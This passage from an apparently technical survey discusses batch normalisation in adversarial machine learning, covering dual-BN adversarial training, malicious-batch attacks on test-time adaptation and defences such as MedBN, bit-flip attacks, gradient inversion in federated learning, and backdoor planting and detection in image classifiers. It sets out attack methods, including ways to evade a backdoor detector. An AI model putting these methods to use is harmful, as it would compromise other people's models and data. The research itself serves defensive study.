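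Zhang and colleagues made each change separately in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for two limits on how much each pixel can be altered. Where a network has two sets, the results are for the adversarial set.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
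|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |

At the larger limit, separate scales and shifts recovered the whole benefit, while separate statistics recovered less than half. This supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the scale and shift matter more. At the smaller limit, though, either change alone recovered more than 90% of the benefit. Xie and Yuille's explanation was therefore incomplete, but separating the statistics does have an effect.

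Xie and Yuille wrote that training on both kinds of image with shared layers could still give robustness on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, or with smaller changes to ImageNet images. The top row also casts doubt on this exception, because the shared network scored 49.8% against 10-step PGD at 8/255, which looks robust, but only 7.0% under AutoAttack.

### How different the two kinds of image are

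Xie and Yuille had supported the idea of two domains by plotting the running statistics of their two sets of layers, which clearly differed. However, the values reaching a normalisation layer have already passed through earlier layers' scales and shifts, which also differed between the two sets. When Zhang and colleagues sent clean and adversarial images through the same scales and shifts, the statistics nearly coincided. The gap was about as large as the one produced by random noise of the same strength, but the noise reduced a normally trained network's accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while adversarial changes reduced it to zero.

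They also ran the test that the experiment by Awais and colleagues lacked. They gathered statistics from either clean or adversarial images, stored them, and measured robust accuracy with those statistics fixed. At a limit of 8/255, the results under AutoAttack were:

| Scale and shift | Source of the statistics | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial set | Adversarial images | 46.2 |
| Adversarial set | Clean images, same scale and shift | 46.6 |
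| Adversarial set | Clean images, clean set's scale and shift | 9.2 |
| Clean set | Clean images | 0.1 |
| Clean set | Adversarial images, same scale and shift | 0.0 |

Using running statistics from adversarial images made no useful difference with either set of scales and shifts. It should have helped if networks were vulnerable mainly because their running statistics came from clean images. The result for the clean set is less informative, because the attack defeated the network almost every time, which could have hidden a small benefit. With the adversarial set, accuracy under attack could have risen or fallen substantially, but it barely changed.

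Wrong statistics can still severely reduce robust accuracy, as the 9.2% result shows. Those statistics came from a network with different scales and shifts, so they did not match the values the layers were receiving. Robust accuracy recovered with statistics from the right network, even though the images were still clean.

### Choosing a set without knowing the input

Separate layers are hard to use in practice because nobody knows at inference whether an image is adversarial, and therefore which set of layers it needs. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained at 8/255 classified 94.9% of clean images correctly with the clean set, but had almost no robust accuracy. With the adversarial set, it classified 46.2% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 12 points. A detector for adversarial images could help by choosing the set, but attackers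 could then try to fool the detector as well.

Choosing which set of batch normalisation layers to use at inference is easy if only one kind of accuracy matters. AdvProp, which introduced the separate layers, uses adversarial images in training to improve accuracy on clean ones, so it needs only the layers for clean images at inference. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) applied separate layers to medical diagnosis.

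Rebuffi and colleagues found a way to avoid switching between sets. If $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ are the parameters that differ, the network can use a fixed blend of them for every image:

$$\phi=b\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-b)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 gradually increases clean accuracy and reduces robustness. The experiments mainly used a vision Transformer with 86 million parameters, where the separate part can be as small as the classification token, a learned list of 768 numbers that the network processes along with the image. Using one token gave 83.6% clean accuracy and almost no robustness, while using the other gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 49.9% robust accuracy. Blending makes the choice once for all images, but it does not remove the trade-off. Training only on adversarial images gave a higher robust accuracy of 56.2%.

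Another solution uses the same batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conflict is between two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, rather than two domains. They added a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on clean and adversarial copies, much as TRADES does. With perturbations of up to 16/255, this raised the shared network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 23.6%, with 68.9% on clean images. Its robust accuracy was slightly higher than that of the network with separate layers, and its clean accuracy was 7 points higher. The statistics were still mixed, so mixing them does not prevent robustness if the training objective handles the conflict.

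### Training without batch normalisation

Removing the batch normalisation layers avoids both the mixed statistics and the difference between training and inference. Normaliser-free robust training (NoFrost) removes them before adversarial training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 74.1% clean accuracy, only 2 percentage points below standard training. But Rebuffi and colleagues report that removing the layers makes the network less robust to stronger attacks, so some of the apparent improvement in the trade-off between accuracy and robustness probably came from testing with weak attacks.

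Removing batch normalisation can also lower both clean and robust accuracy. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a large convolutional network trained on adversarial images had 75.5% clean accuracy with batch normalisation and 65.1% without it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 39.4% with batch normalisation and 34.5% without it. Adversarial training is hard to optimise, and batch normalisation may have helped the network learn enough to outweigh any harm from its statistics.

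Research from 2025 has not settled on how to treat batch normalisation in adversarial training. *DisCoPatch* (2025) still describes the difference between the distributions of clean and adversarial images as an obstacle to batch normalisation, despite the evidence that they are close. *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) builds on findings that layers play different roles in adversarial training, and singles out batch normalisation for its influence.

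*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing the batch normalisation layers increased robustness but noticeably reduced test accuracy and made training harder. It therefore keeps the layers and limits how much they can magnify a change in their input. Reducing a channel's scale $\gamma$ can bring the channel under this limit without changing its running statistics.

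## Attacks through other inputs in the same batch

Test-time adaptation usually lets the other images in a batch affect each prediction, to stay accurate on images unlike the training data. An attacker who gets a few images into a batch can therefore make the network misclassify somebody else's unaltered image. Researchers have shown this on standard benchmarks, but they disagree about how much an attacker would need to know. None of the defences they have tried stops the attacks completely while still using batch statistics.

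### How one value moves the others

Take the batch of 2, 4, 6 and 8 again, and suppose that the 2 comes from an attacker, who replaces it with 22. The mean rises from 5 to 10 and the variance from 5 to 50. Nobody has touched the 8, but its normalised value becomes

$$\frac{8-10}{\sqrt{50}}\approx-0.28.$$

| Untouched value | Clean batch (mean 5, variance 5) | Contaminated batch (mean 10, variance 50) | Running statistics (mean 4, variance 4) |
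|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.45 | −0.57 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.34 | −0.28 | 2.0 |

All three normalised values have fallen and moved closer together. The gap between the values for 4 and 8 has shrunk from 1.79 to 0.57, which leaves a smaller difference for the next layer to use. If a ReLU follows, it now outputs zero for the 6 and the 8, which previously passed through. With running statistics, the attacker's 22 would not have affected the other three values.

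The attacker cannot push the other values as far as they like, because an extreme value raises the variance as well as the mean. Normalised values must average zero and have a variance of one. If a share $p$ of the batch is malicious, it follows that

$$\left|\text{average normalised clean value}\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

When one value in four is malicious, the limit is 0.58, and the 22 already moves the average to −0.57. When 5% of the batch is malicious, the limit is only 0.23. That is a modest shift for a single layer, but ResNet-50 has 53 normalisation layers, and malicious inputs can distort the statistics in every one.

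### An attacker who can see the whole batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues describe the attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attacker has one of three goals: to give one chosen image a chosen wrong label, to raise the error rate on everyone's images, or to attack the chosen image while leaving the others mostly correctly classified. The attacker knows the network's weights just before it adapts and can read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but cannot alter those images or access the training data. In the main tests, the malicious images could have any valid pixel values.

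The researchers attacked six adaptation methods. The simplest only replaces the running statistics with batch statistics. The other five also adjust the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ after each batch. TENT adjusts them to make the network's predictions more confident, and the other four train the network on its own predicted labels in slightly different ways.

The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are copies of the standard test sets with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Each batch held 200 images, and the attacker tried to make the model assign a randomly chosen wrong label to one randomly chosen clean image. The table shows the percentage of batches in which the attack succeeded.

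| Dataset | Malicious images in 200 | Batch statistics only | Five methods that also adjust scale and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2–25.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 82.9–86.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8 | 26.1–32.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100 | 99.9–100 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 57.9–75.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 92.8–98.7 |

On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled only 5% of the batch succeeded more than 92% of the time against all six methods. On CIFAR-10-C, the same share worked about a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues initially suggested that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to attack. That held on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, where the attack succeeded 93% of the time against a ResNet with 28 such layers and 79% against a VGG network with 16. But with 10 malicious images, it succeeded 26% of the time against the ResNet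 and 42% against the VGG network.

The share of malicious images in a batch seems to matter more than their number, as the limit above suggests. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) kept the share at about 20% and varied the batch size from 16 to 200. The attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time at every size.

The attack contaminated the batch statistics and did not account for the changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$. When Wu and colleagues accounted for them, the success rate usually changed by less than a percentage point. The shared statistics are therefore the main weakness, but adaptation depends on them. When the researchers kept the running statistics and let the methods adjust only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, accuracy on corrupted images fell by roughly 15% to 50%.

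An attacker could also degrade predictions across the rest of the batch. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 raised the error rate on the other 180 from 47.8% to 79.0% when the network used batch statistics alone. A targeted attack might attract less attention because it need not cause such a large rise in errors on other images. On CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks succeeded on the chosen image more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the other clean images fell by only about 2 percentage points.

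Visual inspection would not reliably catch the attack either. On ImageNet-C, 32 malicious images were enough for nearly 100% success even when the attacker could change each of their pixels by no more than 8/255, which is almost invisible. Attacks also tended to work better on more heavily corrupted images, where adaptation would be most useful. With five malicious images, the success rate was 48% for images that were merely too bright and 100% for images that were out of focus.

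### Attackers who know less

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier tests exaggerated the danger by giving the attacker a view of the batch that an outsider would rarely have. A cloud service keeps updating its weights, and customers cannot see them. One customer cannot normally read another's images. Repeated queries from one account might raise an alarm, and the attacker cannot expect to fill the whole stream of inputs. In their view, a realistic attacker might know the original model, if it is public, and the service's outputs for the attacker's own images.

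*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that met some of these conditions. The researchers prepared malicious images on substitute models, without seeing the target's weights, and seriously degraded four adaptation methods, but the target models inevitably recovered afterwards. Su and colleagues object that the attacker sent all the malicious images before adaptation to ordinary users' images began, which would be hard to arrange on a live service.

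Su and colleagues found that existing attacks did little under the stricter conditions they set. Across seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, the average error rate was 18.3% with no attack and 20.1% under a version of Wu and colleagues' attack that did not use other people's images. A new attack designed for these conditions raised the average to 36.3%, but the damage varied a lot between methods. TENT's error rose from 19.7% to 73.9%, much worse than the 43.8% error of the same network without adaptation. The error of CoTTA, which averages its weights over time, rose only from 16.5% to 17.5%.

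These results are reassuring about CoTTA's weights but less informative about shared statistics. Su and colleagues describe malicious batches spread through a stream of clean ones, so much of the harm has to reach other users through lasting changes to the weights. They regard an attack tailored to the current batch as a separate matter that can inflate the apparent risk. But a user whose image is misclassified because of other images in the batch has still been attacked. The point about hidden weights also doesn't apply to the simplest form of adaptation, which replaces the statistics and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the original model knows the weights exactly.

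Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*. To increase everybody's error rate, Wu and colleagues' attack uses the correct labels of the clean images, but even an insider would have only the network's predictions. When Rifat and colleagues used predicted labels instead, the attack nearly stopped working. They then designed an attack that needs no labels. The table gives the percentage of clean images misclassified when the network adapts with TENT and 40 of the 200 images are malicious.

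| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 49.4 | 42.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' attack, correct labels | 33.6 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| Wu and colleagues' attack, predicted labels | 20.7 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| New attack, no labels | 38.0 | 62.2 | 50.6 |
| New attack, no labels, original weights only | 36.0 | 60.0 | 48.6 |

In the last row, the attacker had neither the correct labels nor the current weights and still did nearly as much damage, which answers two objections. However, the attacker still needed the clean images in the batch to calculate the changes, so the objection that customers cannot see each other's inputs remains. Wu and colleagues' success rates on single images do not depend on having the correct labels, because the basic targeted attack needs only the wrong label the attacker wants. Their version that keeps most of the other images correctly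 classified does use those images' correct labels.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) found a similar pattern in a federated system, in which several participants adapt a model and regularly combine their updates. Attackers with full access did the most damage, which the paper treats as an upper limit. Attackers who could see neither the current weights nor other people's images still did harm. Both kinds of attack were stronger when the updates were combined more often.

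### Attacks on images with a trigger

*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows only the original model, not the current weights or the adaptation method, and who cannot see other people's images. However, the images they want misclassified must carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a wave-like pattern. Unlike in the earlier attacks, the victim's image must therefore contain something the attacker added, but the attacker never needs access to the image file. For example, they might put a sticker on an object that the victim later photographs.

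In each test, 5% of the images carried the trigger, and the attacker tried to make the network give all of them the same wrong label. Against five adaptation methods, this worked for 79% to 96% of triggered images on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attacker's images in the batch, the network gave the chosen label to fewer than 4% of the triggered images.

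The effect resembles a backdoor, but the attacker does not tamper with the training data or the model file. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, the attack works only when the attacker's images are in the same batch as the triggered ones.

Nguyen and Nguyen also tried to keep the attack hidden. A service that adapts to unlabelled images cannot measure its own accuracy, but it can detect a sudden jump in how often it predicts one label. Attacks that push whole classes towards one label cause such a jump, while the trigger attack kept the mix of predicted labels close to normal. But giving concealment the same weight as success cut the average success rate on CIFAR-10-C from 87% to 38%. The final version gave success more weight and reached 91%.

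### Mixing in the running statistics

Keeping the running statistics at inference prevents this attack. Adapting to each image separately also stops one person's image from affecting another's, but Wu and colleagues note that it usually works less well than adapting to a batch. Most defences therefore still adapt to the batch but try to make its statistics harder for an attacker to shift.

The simplest of these blends the two kinds of statistics:

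$$\bar{\mu}=\tau\mu_{\text{run}}+(1-\tau)\mu_B,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=\tau\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+(1-\tau)\sigma_B^2.$$

The layer uses only batch statistics at $\tau=0$ and only running statistics at $\tau=1$, where the attacker has no influence. In the example with a running mean and variance of 4, setting $\tau$ to 0.6 changes the contaminated mean from 10 to 6.4 and the variance from 50 to 22.4. The value 8 is then normalised to 0.34, compared with 1.72 in the clean batch with the same mixing. It would still pass through a ReLU because it stays positive, but it has fallen by 1.38, compared with 1.62 without mixing. A more extreme malicious value can overcome some of this protection, because as that value grows, mixing only multiplies the greatest possible shift by $\sqrt{1-\tau}$, or about 0.63 here.

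Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images did not drop much until $\tau$ exceeded about 0.6. The statistics of clean and attacked batches were close in most layers but differed sharply in the last few, so they combined mixing with a second defence, which used only running statistics in those last layers. Doing this in up to 16 layers lowered accuracy on corrupted images by about 2 points.

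Together, the two defences cut the attack's success rate against an ordinary network by about 50% when the batch contained 20 malicious images, but by only about 20% when it contained 40. The experiments did not include an attack designed to get round the defences, for instance by doing more of its damage in the earlier layers.

Mixing also did little against the attack that needs no labels. Rifat and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the adaptation method and increased the weight on the running statistics to 0.8. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate under attack fell only from 38.9% to 34.2%, compared with 20.0% without an attack. The best weight differed between adaptation methods, and a service without labelled examples of its new images would struggle to find it.

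### Starting from an adversarially trained network

Adversarial training might help defend against these attacks because the network has already learned from images that disturb its batch statistics. Wu and colleagues tested two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. With 8 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate was about 80% lower than for an ordinary network. With 32 malicious images, the success rate was still above 70%. An attacker can therefore compensate for the network's added robustness by supplying more malicious images.

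How much accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the data. Without adaptation, the adversarially trained networks were about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary one on corrupted ImageNet images, but adapting with batch statistics closed most of that gap. On CIFAR-100-C, they remained less accurate than an ordinary network that also adapted. Cong and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training prevented the damage from their attack but lowered the target's performance. Adversarial training also takes more computation, which makes it harder to use on large datasets, and it is not an option for someone who cannot retrain a model they downloaded.

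### Filtering inputs and slowing the updates

Some adaptation methods ignore images on which the network is unsure, or change the weights only gradually. Su and colleagues added such measures one at a time to a method like TENT and measured the error rate on CIFAR-10-C under their two attacks, one that makes the network uncertain and one that makes it confidently wrong.

| Measures in use | Attack causing uncertainty | Attack causing confident errors |
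|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Ignore uncertain images | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Also require similar answers for edited copies of each image | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Also average the weights over time | 19.8 | 20.2 |

With all three measures, the error was close to the 19.7% that TENT had without an attack. However, these measures mainly protect the weights. A method that ignores uncertain images when it updates the weights may still include them in the batch statistics. Wu and colleagues attacked a version of TENT that filters images this way, and reached a 99.5% success rate on ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images.

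Filters also miss many malicious images, because an attacker can use images that the network classifies with confidence. Park and colleagues started with batches that were 20% malicious and applied two published filters. At least 15% of the remaining images were malicious.

Averaging the weights worked better against the trigger attack at first, reducing its success rate to about 13%. Nguyen and Nguyen then made a simple change to the malicious images, which raised the rate to about 41%. They had not designed the attack around this defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

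### Replacing the mean with the median

An average can move any distance because of one extreme value, while a median cannot. Park and colleagues therefore proposed MedBN, which puts the median $\eta$ of the batch in place of its mean:

$$\eta=\operatorname{median}(x_1,\dots,x_m),\qquad \rho^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\eta)^2.$$

They proved that the median stays within the range of the clean values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. In the worked batch, replacing the 2 with 22 moves the median only from 5 to 7, while the mean moves from 5 to 10. (For an even number of values, the paper takes the upper of the two middle ones instead of their average. That gives 6 and 8, which is the same shift.)

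The spread has no such protection, because $\rho^2$ is still an average. In the contaminated batch it rises from 5 to 59, even more than the ordinary variance does, and the normalised value of the untouched 8 falls from 1.34 to 0.13. A large enough malicious value would push all the clean normalised values towards zero. Park and colleagues also tried measuring the spread with a median. This gave a strong defence but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

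The table shows the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded in the tests. The attacker controlled 20% of each batch on the two CIFAR datasets and 10% on ImageNet-C, and knew which defence the network was using.

| Statistics at inference | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics | 83.9 | 91.8 | 97.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' combined defence | 33.9 | 16.6 | 32.2 |
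| Moving average, with 20% weight on the current batch | 18.2 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| MedBN | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| MedBN with the moving average | 8.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

When there was no attack, MedBN raised the error rate slightly, from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. In a test on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel and one of the three images in each batch was malicious, MedBN reduced the attack's success rate for a chosen pixel from 69% to zero.

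MedBN protected overall accuracy less completely. When the attacker tried to raise the overall error rate on CIFAR-10-C, MedBN reduced the error from 31.0% to 22.3%, still well above the 15.2% without an attack. On ImageNet-C, it removed nearly all the damage, with an error of 69.7% under attack.

Park and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for MedBN that tried to keep the median of the malicious values close to that of the clean ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time against MedBN, compared with 18.4% for their standard attack. But it was also much weaker against ordinary batch statistics, where it succeeded 31.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the standard attack. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how MedBN would hold up against a strong attack designed for it.

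These tests have a more serious problem. A small change to one value usually leaves the median unchanged, so the gradient through the median is zero for nearly every input. An attack that follows gradients then has little to guide it, even if effective malicious images exist. The attacker can avoid this by preparing the images on a copy of the network with ordinary batch normalisation, then sending them to the network with MedBN. Rifat and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10-C and found MedBN largely ineffective. Nguyen and Nguyen also prepared their trigger attack on the original network, and it succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN.

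Testing with direct attacks also made Dent look more robust than it is. The attacks on MedBN in the table probably have low success rates at least partly because it is hard to calculate an attack through a median.

The proof does not rule out these later results, because it shows only that the median's movement is finite. If 40 of 200 values are malicious and all lie above the clean ones, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the clean values. If the clean values follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. Such a shift in one layer may do little harm, but the attacker can try to cause one in every normalisation layer.

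## Attacks that read or alter the stored statistics

Running statistics keep one user's input from affecting another's result, but they also leave a summary of the training data in the model file. An attacker who reads them can make synthetic images that stand in for the training data. In one study, such images were enough to find four bits that ruined a network when flipped. Statistics that participants share during joint training can also help an attacker reconstruct private images, although training mode often makes this harder. Attackers who plant a backdoor during training usually disturb the running statistics, and several defences look for this disturbance.

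### Making images that fit the stored numbers

An attacker can work backwards from the running statistics to images that fit them. They run random noise through the network, compare each channel's mean and variance with the stored ones, and change the pixels to reduce the difference:

$$L_{\text{BN}}(X)=\sum_{l}\left(\lVert\mu_l(X)-\mu_{\text{run},l}\rVert_2^2+\lVert\sigma_l(X)-\sigma_{\text{run},l}\rVert_2^2\right).$$

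Here $X$ is the batch of synthetic images and $l$ runs over the normalisation layers. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change each pixel, as in PGD. The attacker usually also adds a term that makes the network assign each image a chosen label.

The result resembles the training data in general but need not match any particular image. For a channel with a stored mean of 4 and variance of 4, the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 fit, but so do many other sets. More channels narrow the possibilities, but ResNet-50 stores only 53,120 means and variances, while a batch of 128 CIFAR images contains 393,216 colour values, so the statistics alone cannot determine them all.

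### Four changed bits

*BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) used synthetic images to attack a network's weights in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses part of a memory chip until bits flip in nearby parts that it has no permission to write to. Random flips would mostly do little harm, so an earlier method ranked the bits by their effect on the network's loss. Calculating the loss required real test images, which an attacker might not have if, for example, the network handled medical records.

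Ghavami and colleagues replaced the real images with 128 synthetic ones, fitted to the running statistics and to random labels. On CIFAR-100, flipping four bits cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with 8-bit weights from 75.96% to 13.94%. The table compares the average accuracy after 30 flips, over five runs, with the earlier method's.

| Network and dataset | Before the attack | Bits chosen with synthetic images | Bits chosen with real images |
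|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.63 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.34 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.05 | 24.3 | 11.5 |

Synthetic images worked about as well as real ones in the first row and less well in the others, but still well enough to make the networks useless. The attacker needed to know the architecture and every weight. Ghavami and colleagues do not report an attack on physical memory.

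It is also unclear how much the running statistics contributed, because an attack using random noise, or images fitted only to the labels, might have found some of the same bits. Ghavami and colleagues say that noise would not reproduce the statistics of real data, but they do not report either attack.

### Reconstructing private images from gradients

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client calculates a gradient from its own images and sends it to a central server. The server can try to recover the images by gradient inversion, which means starting from a guess, calculating the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjusting the guess until the two gradients match.

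To compare gradients, the server has to run the same function as the client. A client in training mode normalises with the statistics of its private batch, which the server may not know. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) points out that an attacker who uses running statistics instead cannot match gradients computed in training mode.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the code for a leading attack gave the attacker the private batch's statistics. They removed these and tried two substitutes. Normalising the attacker's guess at the images with the running statistics gave poor reconstructions. Calculating statistics from the guess itself, and using the running statistics only to guide it, worked much better on 16 small CIFAR-10 images but still lost some detail. With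 a single, larger ImageNet photograph, the attack no longer produced a recognisable picture.

Clients can keep their running statistics to themselves, as Huang and colleagues assumed they would until training ended. If they share them after every update, the server can calculate the private statistics exactly. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, simply reversed the formula for the moving average:

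$$\mu_B=\frac{\mu_{\text{run}}^{\text{new}}-\lambda\,\mu_{\text{run}}^{\text{old}}}{1-\lambda}.$$

Suppose the server sends a running mean of 4 and the client's batch has a mean of 5. With PyTorch's default momentum of 0.1, the client returns 4.1, and the server calculates 10 × 4.1 − 9 × 4 = 5. The server can recover the variance with a similar formula. The calculation is exact only if the server knows the momentum and the client has made a single update.

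Even with the exact statistics, the attack did not always work. Valadi and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-18, one with normalisation before each convolution and one with it after. They also tested three object detectors, one image at a time. The table shows whether they could reconstruct anything meaningful for each model.

| Network | Client in training mode | Client in inference mode |
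|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before convolution | Yes | Not reported |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after convolution | No | Yes |
| YOLOv8-nano | No | Yes, faintly |
| RetinaNet | No | No |
| DETR (both modes are the same) | No | No |

In inference mode, each normalisation layer applies a fixed affine function, which makes it easier to reconstruct the image from the gradient. In training mode, the layer's mean and variance depend on the image the attacker is trying to find. The mismatch therefore protects the client in two of these networks. Other factors also matter, since RetinaNet resisted the attack in both modes and one ResNet-18 leaked even in training mode.

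Valadi and colleagues also measured how well the gradients guided an attacker. They moved step by step from random noise to the true image, and at each step checked whether any of ten random moves of the same size would have matched the gradient better. For YOLOv8-nano, at least one random move did better 97% of the time in training mode and never in inference mode. For RetinaNet, this happened 88% of the time in training mode and 68% in inference mode, so inference mode again gave the attacker more guidance, even though the full attack failed.

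These results come from one target per setting, and the researchers judged success partly by eye. Their similarity scores overlapped, ranging from 0.030 to 0.054 for the ResNet-18 that leaked and from 0.013 to 0.041 for the one that resisted, so the score alone could not separate success from failure. The YOLOv8-nano network was also untrained. If its running statistics still had their usual starting values of 0 and 1, its normalisation layers barely changed their inputs in inference mode, and a trained detector might leak less.

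Federated YOLOv8 clients would normally train with batch normalisation in training mode. But Xie and Yuille's method uses fixed running statistics late in adversarial training, which would put a client's batch normalisation in inference mode and could make the client's images easier to reconstruct.

An attacker can also use one network's running statistics to help reconstruct data from another. Valadi and colleagues describe an earlier attack, GradViT, that recovered images from the gradients of vision Transformers by adjusting its candidate images to better match the statistics of a separately trained convolutional network. These statistics supplied general information about what photographs look like. Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable in most modern networks, but they exclude attacks that use such learned knowledge.

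### How backdoor training disturbs the averages

Attackers often plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, instead put malicious code in the loss calculation of a training program. The code made copies of the images with the trigger added during training, so the attacker never needed to see the data or the finished model.

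Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that a batch of identically labelled inputs can overwhelm the running statistics. Images that share a label or a trigger tend to produce similar values, so their mean and variance differ from those of a mixed batch, even though the normalisation formulas do not use labels. Separate batches of clean and adversarial images would cause the same mismatch.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4 on clean images, and the trigger adds 6 to each value. If training alternates between clean batches and triggered batches, the running mean settles near 7. Training mode turns a typical clean value of 4 into 0, but inference mode turns it into −1.5. The network would then do badly on clean images, and its owner might notice.

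Mixing a few triggered images into each batch avoids the problem. If they make up a tenth of the batch, its mean is 4.6 and its variance is 7.24, and the running statistics approach these values. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore checks for batch normalisation and alters only a fraction of the inputs. Their ResNet-18, trained from scratch on ImageNet, kept its 65.3% accuracy on ordinary images and labelled 99% of triggered images as hens. They did not report how much damage fully triggered batches would have done.

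### Finding a backdoor from the statistics

Even a mixed batch leaves evidence. In the example, the stored mean is 4.6 and the stored variance 7.24, while clean images give 4 and 4. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, look for such differences by running a few clean images through a suspect model. For each channel they calculate

$$D=\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_{\text{run}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}-\frac{1}{2},$$

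where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the clean images. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, and it is zero when they are identical. The defence removes any channel whose value is far above the average for its layer, by three standard deviations on CIFAR-10, and does not retrain the network.

With 500 clean images, this reduced the success rates of seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 from 94–100% to 0.6–7.0%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Ten images were enough against three of the attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, six of seven attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but one that uses reflections as its trigger still succeeded 24% of the time.

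The defence depends on how much poisoned data the attacker used. In the example channel, $D$ is about 0.098 when 10% of the images carry the trigger but only 0.002 when 1% do. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, also notes that the method assumes some filters have biased statistics.

An attacker with access to the model file could remove that bias by recalibrating the network on clean images before releasing it. The stored and fresh statistics would then agree, and the backdoor might become stronger. A triggered value of 10 normalises to 2.0 with the original running statistics and to 3.0 with the clean ones. Zheng and colleagues did not test their defence against this recalibration.

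*PBP* (2024) uses the stored statistics to repair backdoored malware classifiers. Clean data lack the trigger, so the defender partly rebuilds the backdoor by training a model on clean data until the inputs to each layer match the means and variances stored in the backdoored model. The neurons that change most during this training probably carried the backdoor, so the defender concentrates the repair on them.

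### Turning a backdoor off without changing a weight

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, changed only the running mean and variance. They put the trigger on a few images, ran them through the network and let the running averages update. They tested this on a ResNet-20 that recognises traffic signs.

| Type of trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
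|---|---|---|---|---|
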